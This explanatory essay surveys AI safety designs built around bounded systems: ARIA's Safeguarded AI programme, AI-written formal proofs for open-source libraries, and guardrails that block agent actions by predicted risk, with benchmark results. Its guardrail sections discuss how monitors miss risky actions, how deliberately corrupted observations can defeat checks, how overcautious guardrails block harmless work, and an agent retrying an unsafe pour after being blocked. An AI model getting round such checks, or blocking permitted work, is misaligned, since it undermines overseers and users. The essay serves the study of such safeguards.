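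In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised statement of the programme's aims from May 2026, Ammann writes that the original goal was to show leading AI systems doing valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers", which let through only outputs they can certify.

At first the work followed this plan. Nine teams were developing applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That June, a notice in DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) advertised £18 million for a single new organisation that would lead the machine learning.

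ARIA cancelled that competition shortly before applications closed and put the £18 million into the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the skills the new organisation was meant to develop, and that ARIA probably would not have found a suitable applicant anyway.

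ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though it let the existing projects run to their scheduled end. ARIA's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the programme had assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that progress had proved this wrong. The assumption mattered because a gatekeeper protects the public only if people can't bypass its verifier and get dangerous plans from an ordinary chatbot.

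Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. The programme also acknowledges in its revised aims that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient, for instance by proving that important software has no flaws that AI-assisted attackers could exploit.

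HACMS, an earlier American military programme, is a good precedent for this. Its formally verified components withstood long attacks by professional hackers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help to do the same for software and hardware in everyday use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a plan to work in eight-week sprints, so that teams can raise their targets as AI improves.

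The results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists about two dozen groups working on theory, many of them on mathematical languages for describing uncertain systems and proofs about them. A team studying medicine supplies interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of its processes, and is working with companies on trials. These are pieces of a guaranteed safe system, but they don't yet show how much performance such a system would lose or how often its model of a real supply chain would be wrong.

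ARIA's changes of aim are mixed evidence about the approach. Dalrymple stopped the machine-learning work because general-purpose models were improving so quickly, and that improvement helps a design that can use any model to write its plans and proofs. But the original programme was also meant to test the harder claim that AI could run physical systems under a guarantee, and ARIA dropped the second round of that test before finding out whether it could. ARIA still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The programme ends in late 2027.

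### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Writing proofs now takes much less work than it used to. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with people from Anthropic and the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Proofs like these used to take experts years.

The libraries all belonged to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can find faults but can't show that none remain. There are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes, and a computer testing a million per second would need 38 billion years to try them all.

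According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program converted each existing fuzz test into a formal specification, and Claude then had to prove that the library met it. The proofs cover all inputs up to 64 megabytes. The attempt exposed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in libexpat, a library for reading structured text, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. Claude also prepared the fixes.

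*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that would take a person 50,000 hours to read at one line per second, or about 25 years of full-time work. A proof checker called Rocq can check them instead. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed this division of labour, in which a powerful, untrusted AI writes the proofs and a checker verifies them. They had imagined a specialised prover trained only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world. Claude is a general-purpose model, which made the work easier to start but removes that extra protection.

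The other two parts of the guarantee took little extra work here because most of it was already done. Programmers had written the fuzz tests over many years. The property is simple. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the program must finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The world model describes a type of processor called RISC-V and the Linux operating system, both of which people designed and documented, whereas few parts of the natural world are documented that well.

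The proofs also leave out much about the software. A library for opening photographs could turn every picture black and still never crash. Claude did prove something closer to correctness for zlib, the data-compression code in Linux, by showing that it follows the published standard for the format. That was possible because engineers had agreed on the standard long before.

People who sell or study verification have noticed the same shift. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer got 16 fixes for a software tool from a couple of short requests to Claude. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct, and that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their company makes its money from that work, but others share their caution. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification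 is Not Verifiable*, is also very optimistic about the technology but doesn't feel confident in a system just because somebody has verified it. Ammann's plan for ARIA likewise treats specifications and assumptions as the parts that people will have to audit most carefully, and funds research to help them do so.

An AI like Claude could probably now prove that the dam gate's software won't crash, whatever readings it gets from the gauges. But whether a release meets the council's 1% limit depends on rain, soil and how the river behaves. To prove that it does, hydrologists would still have to build a flood model and check it against individual storms to find out how far to trust it.

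## Using learned predictions to block harmful actions

If the hydrologists have no flood model good enough to prove safety, the dam's owners can still use a learned model as a guardrail. Before each release, the model predicts what would happen, and a few lines of code block the release if the predicted chance of harm is too high. Developers can put such a guardrail around almost any agent, including the end-to-end systems they already sell. It doesn't prove that the agent is safe, so its value depends on how good the predictions are and how the system uses them.

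### Comparing an action with doing nothing

The simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as the council's 1%. Scientist AI's guardrail instead compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining. Bengio and colleagues state the rule in log-odds, which turn a probability p into

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The guardrail blocks an output when

logit Q(H | c, release it) − logit Q(H | c, abstain) ≥ threshold

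Here H is the harmful event, c is the current situation, and Q is the Predictor's probability. A threshold of ln 2, or about 0.69, blocks any output that would at least double the odds of harm.

Suppose the dam's default is to open the gate fully, with a flood risk of 0.5%, and a planner proposes releasing only 1 unit, with a risk of 2%. The log-odds of a flood are −5.29 for the default and −3.89 for the plan. The plan's log-odds are 1.40 higher, so the guardrail blocks it.

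This comparison doesn't count harm that would happen anyway against an action. In a storm so severe that every option has a flood risk above 1%, the council's limit would block them all, while Scientist AI's rule would still allow any option no riskier than the default. But the rule works badly if the default is dangerous. If abstaining means leaving the gate shut, with a flood risk of 8%, even a plan with a 14% risk would pass, because it doesn't double the odds. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need separate analysis, and that an agent needs a cautious default action.

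Log-odds also give small risks a lot of weight. A rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 counts as much as a rise from 1% to about 9%. That makes sense if H is a catastrophe, but if H is a minor harm, it would block many actions whose added risk hardly matters.

### Judging by the worst plausible theory

Both rules need a probability of harm, and theories that fit the data may disagree about it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where one of the theories is right but we don't know which. If a guardrail combines their predictions, the other theories can outweigh the one that correctly predicts harm. A guardrail that uses the highest probability of harm given by any of the theories can't underestimate the risk, as long as one of them is right.

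Before one storm, the dam's model has two theories. The first, with a weight of 90%, says the ground is dry and gives a flood risk of 0.3% for releasing 2 units. The second, with a weight of 10%, says the ground is soaked and gives a risk of 5%. The average is

0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.77%

which is under the council's 1% limit, so the release passes. Judged by the worse theory, the risk is 5% and the guardrail blocks the release.

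Some far-fetched theory predicts disaster for almost any action, so the guardrail needs a rule for which theories to take seriously. The 2024 paper ranks them from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The soaked-ground theory has 10% of a combined 100%, so it counts if α is 0.1 or less. The bound is then

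P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every moment and for every action if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

The bound holds because a true theory is unlikely to lose most of its probability as data arrive. On average, one divided by its posterior probability doesn't rise, much like the numbers in the AI's certificate for the storm. For a true theory that starts at 50%, this quantity starts at 2, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 10. The theory therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 5%. While it stays above 5%, it counts as plausible for any α below 0.05. If both of the dam's theories started at 50% and the engineer wants 90% confidence, an α of 0.04 is small enough, and the guardrail blocks the release.

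With many theories, the bound becomes extremely conservative. Under the usual prior favouring short theories, a true theory of 20 bits has a probability of about one in a million. For 90% confidence, α must then be below about one in ten million, so a theory with a tiny share of the probability could block an action. The true theory's prior is unknown, because nobody knows which theory is true. The bound also requires the true theory to be among those the system considers.

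The paper has a simpler bound for independent observations. With enough of them, the guardrail can multiply each theory's posterior probability by the harm it predicts, and use the predicted harm of the theory with the largest product as the bound. In the dam example, the products are 0.27% for dry ground and 0.5% for soaked ground, so the bound is again the 5% predicted for soaked ground. Bengio and colleagues call the independence assumption unrealistic, and the result doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

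Both bounds were tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent had to learn which arms paid best, but the machine exploded if a payout was too high, so profit conflicted with safety. Across 10,000 games of up to 25 turns, guardrails with a very small α rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but meant the agent earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the cautious guardrail performed much like one that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

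Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed to stop the machine exploding when the limit was a 10% risk per action. If every action carried that risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns would be about 93%.

### The price of false alarms

Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted by a false alarm. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 2% of safe actions, an agent has about a 45% chance of getting through 40 safe steps without one. Most alarms can also be false when harmful actions are rare. Suppose 5 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful, and the guardrail catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 2% of the others. It would raise about 20 false alarms and 4 or 5 real ones. A person who reviews every alarm may soon start approving the blocked actions without looking.

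Collecting more information can resolve some false alarms. Suppose the engineer measures the soil and gets a reading that is five times as likely if the ground is dry as if it is soaked. The probability of the soaked-ground theory falls from 10% to about 2.2%. With α at 0.04, the theory no longer counts, and the release passes. Measuring takes time, and some questions can't be settled by a quick measurement. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the open problems and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent.

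### Where the predictions go wrong

A world model that generally predicts well may still be unsafe to rely on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in October, describes six stages through which errors become unsafe decisions. The examples here apply those stages to the dam.

| Stage | Possible error at the dam |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | The records include no storm on soaked ground |
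| State and memory | The system loses track of a jammed side gate |
| Dynamics and imagination | The model predicts that the river will rise too slowly |
| Evaluation and planning | The score leaves out the next valley |
| Action and control | The gate opens ten minutes late |
| Feedback and update | A broken gauge reports low water, and the model learns from it |

A guardrail may fail to detect an error at any of these stages. If it predicts with the same model as the planner, its predictions will have the same errors, including those the planner exploits.

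Different types of model are likely to miss different things. Models that compress the world into a short summary may leave out a hazard, and those trained only to support a task may discard details that matter for safety but don't affect reward. Video models can produce realistic footage of physically impossible events. Models that track separate objects may miss rare or hidden ones. When one system both predicts and acts, or two systems learn from the same data, the predictor and the actor may fail in the same situations.

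All these errors can arise by accident, for example from incomplete data or a poor objective. People can also deliberately cause errors in such checks by interfering with the data or observations the checks rely on.

### Testing each step from prediction to action

A guardrail can fail because its predictions are wrong or because the agent uses them badly. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities separately in November, using two sets of simulated tasks. HarnessAudit resembles office work, with rules on which tools, files and information an agent may use, and IS-Bench consists of household chores. Seven language models made predictions, and four of them also acted as agents.

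The first experiment compared agents working without predictions, with predictions they could request but were free to ignore, and with compulsory checks. During these checks, the guardrail blocked actions that looked too risky and sent them back for revision. Each agent normally used its own underlying model as the predictor. The table gives results without predictions, then with compulsory checks.

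| Agent | Office safety score | Office completion score | Chores completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Compulsory checks made all four agents safer at office work, although three of them completed fewer tasks. On chores, only Gemini clearly benefited, and GLM did noticeably worse. The "not always" in the paper's title is therefore fair, but the office results are good evidence that blocking can help.

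Optional predictions had less effect, changing the office safety scores by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. Agents requested them in 25% to 47% of office tasks and at most 16% of chores. After a prediction about office work, the agents changed their next action about nine times in ten, but their rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one never exceeded 20%.

An average office task used about 135,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) without predictions and 850,000 with compulsory checks, or 6.3 times as many. Token use on chores roughly tripled. These are large increases for a gain of 3 to 10 points in office safety.

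Zhao and colleagues also gave Qwen a different model as its predictor, which might have kept the predictor from repeating Qwen's mistakes. Compulsory checks improved office safety by 2.7 points with Gemini as the predictor and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, less than the 8.3 points gained when Qwen checked itself. Task completion again fell slightly.

The second experiment compared predictions with what happened in recorded tasks, up to six actions ahead for office work and three for chores. Accuracy was a poor guide to safety. For example, if 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, a predictor that flags only 10 of them and raises no false alarms is 96% accurate but misses 80% of the risks. Zhao and colleagues found that several models often had high accuracy but missed many risky actions. Several also missed more risks when predicting further ahead. Predicting one step at a time didn't consistently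 solve the problem.

The third experiment altered the predictions to see whether their content mattered. The table shows the office results for Qwen with compulsory checks.

| What Qwen received | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

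Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't always use the information in predictions. The results with irrelevant explanations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the guardrail kept the original judgement of whether each action was risky. It could still block the right actions while giving useless reasons, which may explain why Qwen stayed safe but finished less work. Gemini became less safe when the explanations were irrelevant, so their content did affect that agent's behaviour.

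The reversed predictions show that a safety score means little without a completion score. Although this guardrail was designed to be wrong, Qwen's safety score rose, probably because the guardrail blocked so many harmless actions that the agent did very little. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety this way, but 4.7 for completion.

Trying an action in a copy of the environment gave the agent a real result instead of a prediction. Qwen and GLM were no safer with real results than with predictions, but Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score improved slightly. The result covers only the action tested, and agents still broke rules later in the task.

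In one chore, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the pour and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor rated the risk at 0.45, with the explanation that the strip was still on but careful pouring could manage the hazard. That was below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail allowed the pour, which failed the safety check.

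### Training a guardrail to look ahead

Most of the models in those tests were general-purpose models instructed to predict risk. Training a model for the job may work better. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail called Vanguard, which writes a short forecast of where an agent's task is heading, then uses the forecast to judge whether the task is safe. They trained it on 75,180 examples from simulated tasks, with labels from GPT-5.5. Training rewarded forecasts for matching what happened next and for leading to correct judgements.

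Across four sets of tests, agents failed safety checks or fell for attacks 39.7% of the time without a guardrail, 23.0% on average with six other defences, and 7.1% with Vanguard. Vanguard helped most on LPS-Bench, which tests whether agents notice risks in long plans. It cut the failure rate there from 84.2% to 7.5%, while the best competing defence cut it to 32.3%.

The forecasts contributed to these gains. On three of the benchmarks, the average failure rate was 7.2% with Vanguard and 14.9% with a version trained without forecasting. Giving Vanguard a summary of what actually happened next reduced the rate to 5.2%, so this guardrail benefited from better predictions.

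Xiong and colleagues used only one benchmark, with 97 harmless tasks, to measure how much false alarms hinder agents. Agents completed 68.0% of these tasks both with Vanguard and with no guardrail. A more cautious version of Vanguard cut the average failure rate to 3.4%, but agents then completed only 46.4% of the harmless tasks.

Vanguard also had difficulty predicting far ahead, consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that distant risks are harder to predict. The average failure rate was 28.0% when Vanguard was given only the first quarter of each task, 17.5% when given half, and 7.2% when given the whole task. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much of Vanguard's advantage came from its training. Xiong and colleagues also took some of their risk categories from the research behind their benchmarks, so Vanguard may do worse on unfamiliar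 dangers.

Guardrails can perform poorly even when they don't need to look ahead. *OSGuard* (2026) tests whether they can classify single actions on a computer as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, was right 60.2% of the time with a simple prompt. DeAction, a guardrail introduced with a different benchmark, scored 58% using the same model. DeAction had done better than the simple prompt on another set of computer tasks, so an advantage on one benchmark may not carry over to the next.

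None of these guardrails was Scientist AI. LawZero lists no guardrail test among its published research. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Bengio said in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that a guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that LawZero hoped to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training one on the scale of the leading models. Zhao and colleagues' agents and predictors mostly used the same model, so they were equally capable, but the guardrails still missed risks. Scientist AI would therefore have to be better at judging harm than a general-purpose model of similar ability, and large enough to match the agents it monitors.

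## Arguments over whether bounded designs can compete

A guardrail as capable as the agent it monitors would be expensive to train, and its only benefit to buyers would be fewer accidents. Other bounded designs would burden their users more, because people would have to make the final decision or the AI would have to work in steps they can follow. People argued about whether such designs could survive competition long before companies sold AI agents.

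### Paying to remove the human

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools because users will pay more for them and because acting makes an AI more intelligent. Gwern's example for the first claim is that drivers who use Google Maps want to reach their destination, and good directions are only a substitute.

A tool leaves the last step to a person, who becomes the slowest part of the process as the AI improves. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one step can't save more time than that step takes. Gwern gives the example of a share-trading system in which a person accounts for half of the delay, so faster software can at most double the system's speed.

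Suppose an AI takes 50 minutes to plan the dam's releases and an engineer takes 10 minutes to check the plan.

| AI's speed | Planning | Checking | Total | Speed gained by dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 min | 10 min | 60 min | 1.2 times |
| 10 times faster | 5 min | 10 min | 15 min | 3 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.5 min | 10 min | 10.5 min | 21 times |

The engineer works equally fast in every row, but the owners lose more and more by waiting. Eventually they might prefer an AI that decides without the engineer, even if its decisions are somewhat worse.

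The person may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", people play with a computer's help. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 more and more wins came from human errors, some as trivial as a mouse slip.

This argument is strong where speed matters and results are easy to score. It is weaker for a dam that needs one decision a day, where decades may pass before a storm reveals a bad policy. It also applies mainly to designs that keep a person in the loop. LeCun's planner and an automatic guardrail would both work without one, so they would require computing time rather than minutes of an engineer's time.

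Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects that the pressure to adopt them will remain. So far, companies have behaved much as the essay predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the industry's work on agents to user demand and business sense.

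### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also claims that a system learns faster if it can choose its own data. Suppose one of 64 sections of an embankment is leaking, and a test at any of the 63 joints between them shows whether the leak is upstream or downstream. An engineer who had to choose all the tests in advance would need all 63 to be sure of finding the leak, but one who chose each test after seeing the last result would need only six, because each test can halve the number of sections that could be leaking.

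*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists many such choices, including which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. The essay also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decide to only answer questions. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help.

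The proof compares the best possible systems, which developers may not know how to train. Many of the choices on Gwern's list don't require the kind of agent that worries Bengio. For example, a network rewarded only for accurate predictions can learn which words to give more weight. Consequence-invariant training forbids rewarding a system for its effects on the world, but still allows rewards for using data and computing time well.

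Experiments are a harder case because they require action. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive AI must run experiments, ask questions and adapt to the answers. They reply that the scaffold can do this while the Predictor only predicts. To find the leak, the scaffold could query the Predictor for the probability that the leak is upstream of each joint, then test the joint whose probability is closest to 50%. A few lines of code would find the leak this way in six tests, without training anything on the consequences of its actions.

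The results would go to the Predictor as information for the current question. The Predictor's training data would also include records of past tool use, so it could learn to predict what a search or simulation would return. The scaffold could use these predictions to decide which searches were worth running.

The leak is an easy case because the question is fixed and the value of each test is simple to calculate. In a long research project, an experiment may be valuable mostly for the questions it raises. Bengio and colleagues would let developers train a component to choose experiments that improve predictions, but would not let them reward it for finding a working drug. An agent rewarded for finding a drug might find one sooner, since many experiments improve predictions about things that don't matter to patients.

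Their reply therefore shows that a system can run experiments even if its Predictor doesn't act, but not that such a system would keep up with an agent. Language models give each side some support. They learned most of what they know by predicting text they didn't choose, and Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. But developers then add reinforcement learning because it makes the models better at completing tasks.

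### Learning causes without acting

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that it may be impossible to understand the world without acting on it, because correlations don't reveal causes.

| Release | Days | Days with floods | Flood rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Light | 800 | 8 | 1% |

Perhaps heavy releases cause the floods. Or perhaps storms cause both, as in the earlier example, and the size of the release makes no difference. If the records leave out the weather, both explanations fit the data perfectly, and another 10,000 days of the same records wouldn't show which is right.

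The explanations differ on what would happen if somebody set the gate without regard to the weather. Storms come on 20% of days, so if storms cause the floods, the flood rate would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8% for either release.

| Explanation | Flood rate with heavy releases every day | Flood rate with light releases every day |
|---|---|---|
| Releases cause floods | 10% | 1% |
| Storms cause floods | 2.8% | 2.8% |

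An engineer could find out by tossing a coin each morning to choose the release, so that releases no longer depended on the storms. The critique concludes that Bengio's team will always be behind labs that let their AI explore.

One commenter replied that useful assumptions about causes are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe what causes what. Another reply was that a system relying on such descriptions would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

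Neither comment accounts for experiments that other people have already done. The Predictor's data would include medical studies, including randomised trials in which researchers assigned treatments by chance. Where no such experiment exists, the scaffold or a person could run one. The confounding problem shows that somebody has to intervene, but not that the Predictor itself must do so.

Until somebody intervenes, an honest Predictor can only report its uncertainty. If it gave the two explanations equal weight, it would estimate a 6.4% flood rate for daily heavy releases, which is less useful than the result of deciding releases by coin toss for a season.

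Bengio and colleagues would add new experimental results to the training data only for a later Predictor, although the current one could use them as context. How much this delay matters depends on how fast experiments are. It could be a serious handicap in robotics, where a robot learning to grip objects may need thousands of attempts and an agent can train on each one as it goes. It would matter much less in medicine, where a trial takes years whichever system proposed it.

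### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a broader case against building human ideas into AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of research, general methods that use more computation had proved the most effective by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if available computation were fixed, so they improve their systems by adding human knowledge. This helps for a while, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes these systems.

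Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and the program's win dismayed them.

Suppose experts build a flood forecaster that is wrong 15% of the time. A general-purpose network starts at 30%, but its error rate falls by a fifth each time its developers double the computation. After four doublings, it is wrong about 12% of the time. If the price of computation halves every two years, developers on a fixed budget need eight years to reach that rate, while developers willing to spend 16 times as much can reach it at once.

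Of the designs covered here, cognitive emulation is the most vulnerable to this argument because it aims to build in human ways of reasoning. One commenter on Conjecture's proposal thought it resembled approaches that researchers had tried without success before deep learning. Another said that work on a competitive system built from scratch would have needed to start years earlier. A third replied that a rival project to sequence the human genome began about seven years after the first and finished at about the same time. But that rival used a different technology. A late start would also matter less for cognitive emulation if its method were faster than the alternative, but Conjecture didn't claim that it was.

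Leahy and Alfour offer the relational model as an example of good theory beating brute force. This way of organising data using formal logic was proposed in 1969 and still dominates databases after more than 50 years of intense competition. It is a fair example of a principled design that lasted, but people can define exactly which records a database should return, whereas cognitive software is meant for jobs that nobody can define so precisely. Leahy and Alfour also concede that developers can make AI more capable by adding data without understanding it any better, which they consider perverse but which is close to Sutton's point.

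Keeping a world model separate from a planner is compatible with the bitter lesson. The winning chess program was built this way, with the rules of chess as its world model and search as its planner. A system that learns its world model from data and plans by searching can use more computation for both. The bitter lesson is a stronger objection to guaranteed safe AI where it relies on experts to write or audit the model, because their time doesn't get cheaper as computers do.

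Scientist AI would also use large-scale learning, and Bengio and colleagues expect its accuracy to improve with data and computation. But this improvement may be slow. The system can average over several sets of statements from the Explainer, which shrinks the random part of the error with the square root of the number of sets. If the typical random error from one set is 30 percentage points, averaging 9 sets cuts it to 10 points, but cutting it to 1 point takes 900 sets. Averaging also doesn't remove mistakes that all the sets share. The guarantee that accuracy improves with computation therefore doesn't show that Scientist AI would improve as fast as an end-to-end system on the same budget.

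### A theorem about agents and world models

An explicit world model is a competitive disadvantage only if end-to-end agents can do without a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions they can't, because the policy of any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals contains enough information to work out how the agent's environment behaves.

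The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other. The probabilities of each action's outcomes must not change over time. The agent receives a goal and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

A goal can be a chain of up to n steps, such as bringing the reservoir to level 5 and then to level 3, or a choice between several chains. The agent must achieve every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible probability is 80%, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

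Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Somebody who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate, P̂, such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method works like offering the agent bets. Suppose opening the gate at level 6 lowers the reservoir to level 5 on 30% of attempts. A researcher gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press the left button and then see the reservoir drop at most r times in 20 attempts, or press the right button and then see it drop more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes, so a perfect agent presses the button for the more likely one.

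| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 76% | Right |
| 5 | 42% | 58% | Right |
| 6 | 61% | 39% | Left |
| 7 | 77% | 23% | Left |

The agent switches at 6, so the researcher estimates the probability as 6/20, or 30%, without looking inside the agent. A less reliable agent gives a rougher estimate. If δ is 0.3, the agent could switch at 5, because 42% is more than 70% of 58%, and the estimate would be 25%.

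Longer goals make the estimate more accurate. If P is 20% and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 6 percentage points when n is 101 and 0.6 points when n is 10,001. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If an action causes a flood 0.1% of the time and n is 101, the estimate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.57%. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without knowing much about the rare disasters that people would most want a world model to predict.

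Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent need not contain a world model if it pursues only immediate results. A dam controller that plans one day ahead could choose the best release, 1 unit, without having learned the probability of a flood.

An experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records could handle longer goals, and the method recovered more accurate world models from these agents. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption.

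*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. But Cifuentes points out that the goals in the proof for partly hidden environments require little skill. After making the right first choice, the agent can achieve them by moving at random. If the agent also had to be quick, the result might no longer hold.

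Real systems are often good at some tasks and poor at others. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives related results for agents that do well only on average over a specified set of tasks. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent isn't reliably competent across the goals, its behaviour may fit both the true model of the environment and a wrong one.

Supporters of separate world models can use the theorem to argue that end-to-end training doesn't avoid the difficulty of modelling the world. Richens and colleagues conclude that the theorem removes a main reason for avoiding explicit models, since a general agent has to learn a world model anyway. They also suggest extracting world models from capable agents and using them to help check plans, which could benefit guaranteed safe AI in fields where people can't write a good model themselves.

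Supporters of end-to-end systems can use the same result to argue that developers don't need to build a separate world model if training for many goals already produces one inside the network.

The theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because it concerns what information a policy contains, not how hard that information is to learn or use. The rules of chess contain all the information needed for perfect play, but a program that knows only the rules has to search through a vast number of positions. Training does much of that work in advance, so a trained policy can choose a move faster. A separate planner can adapt more easily to a new objective, as the dam's did when the engineer raised the penalty for a flood.

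Extracting a model could also be slow. A reservoir with 100 levels and three possible releases has 30,000 transition probabilities. At five bets each, a researcher would need 150,000. Nobody could list all the states of a hospital or a city. Richens and colleagues leave methods for larger scales to future research.

Even if developers want explicit world models, they may not keep them separate from the part of the system that acts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes growing interest in learned world models, but also newer systems that blur the boundary between predicting the world and generating actions. Such a system could succeed commercially without the safety advantages of separation.

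### What buyers would pay for

Leahy and Alfour accepted that cognitive emulation still needed a great deal of research, so it would take longer to develop than end-to-end AI. Its chains of steps would also be too slow for some tasks.

Conjecture hoped that reliability would make up for this. It argued that GPT-4 might give a wrong answer without the user knowing, whereas users could read and correct a CoEm's steps. Suppose a company can choose between two systems with the following results.

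| Result | End-to-end system | Bounded system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 85% |
| Passed to a person | 0% | 13% |
| Wrong, and nobody notices | 5% | 2% |

A correct job earns 10, a job passed to a person earns nothing, and an unnoticed error costs L. The end-to-end system is worth 9.5 − 0.05L per job and the bounded one 8.5 − 0.02L, so the bounded system is worth more if an error costs more than about 33. A shop writing product descriptions would probably choose the end-to-end system, but a hospital calculating doses might not.

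This advantage disappears if the end-to-end system becomes reliable enough. If it got 99% of jobs right, it would be the better choice however serious an error was. Conjecture's case therefore depended on large networks remaining unreliable and on readable steps preventing mistakes.

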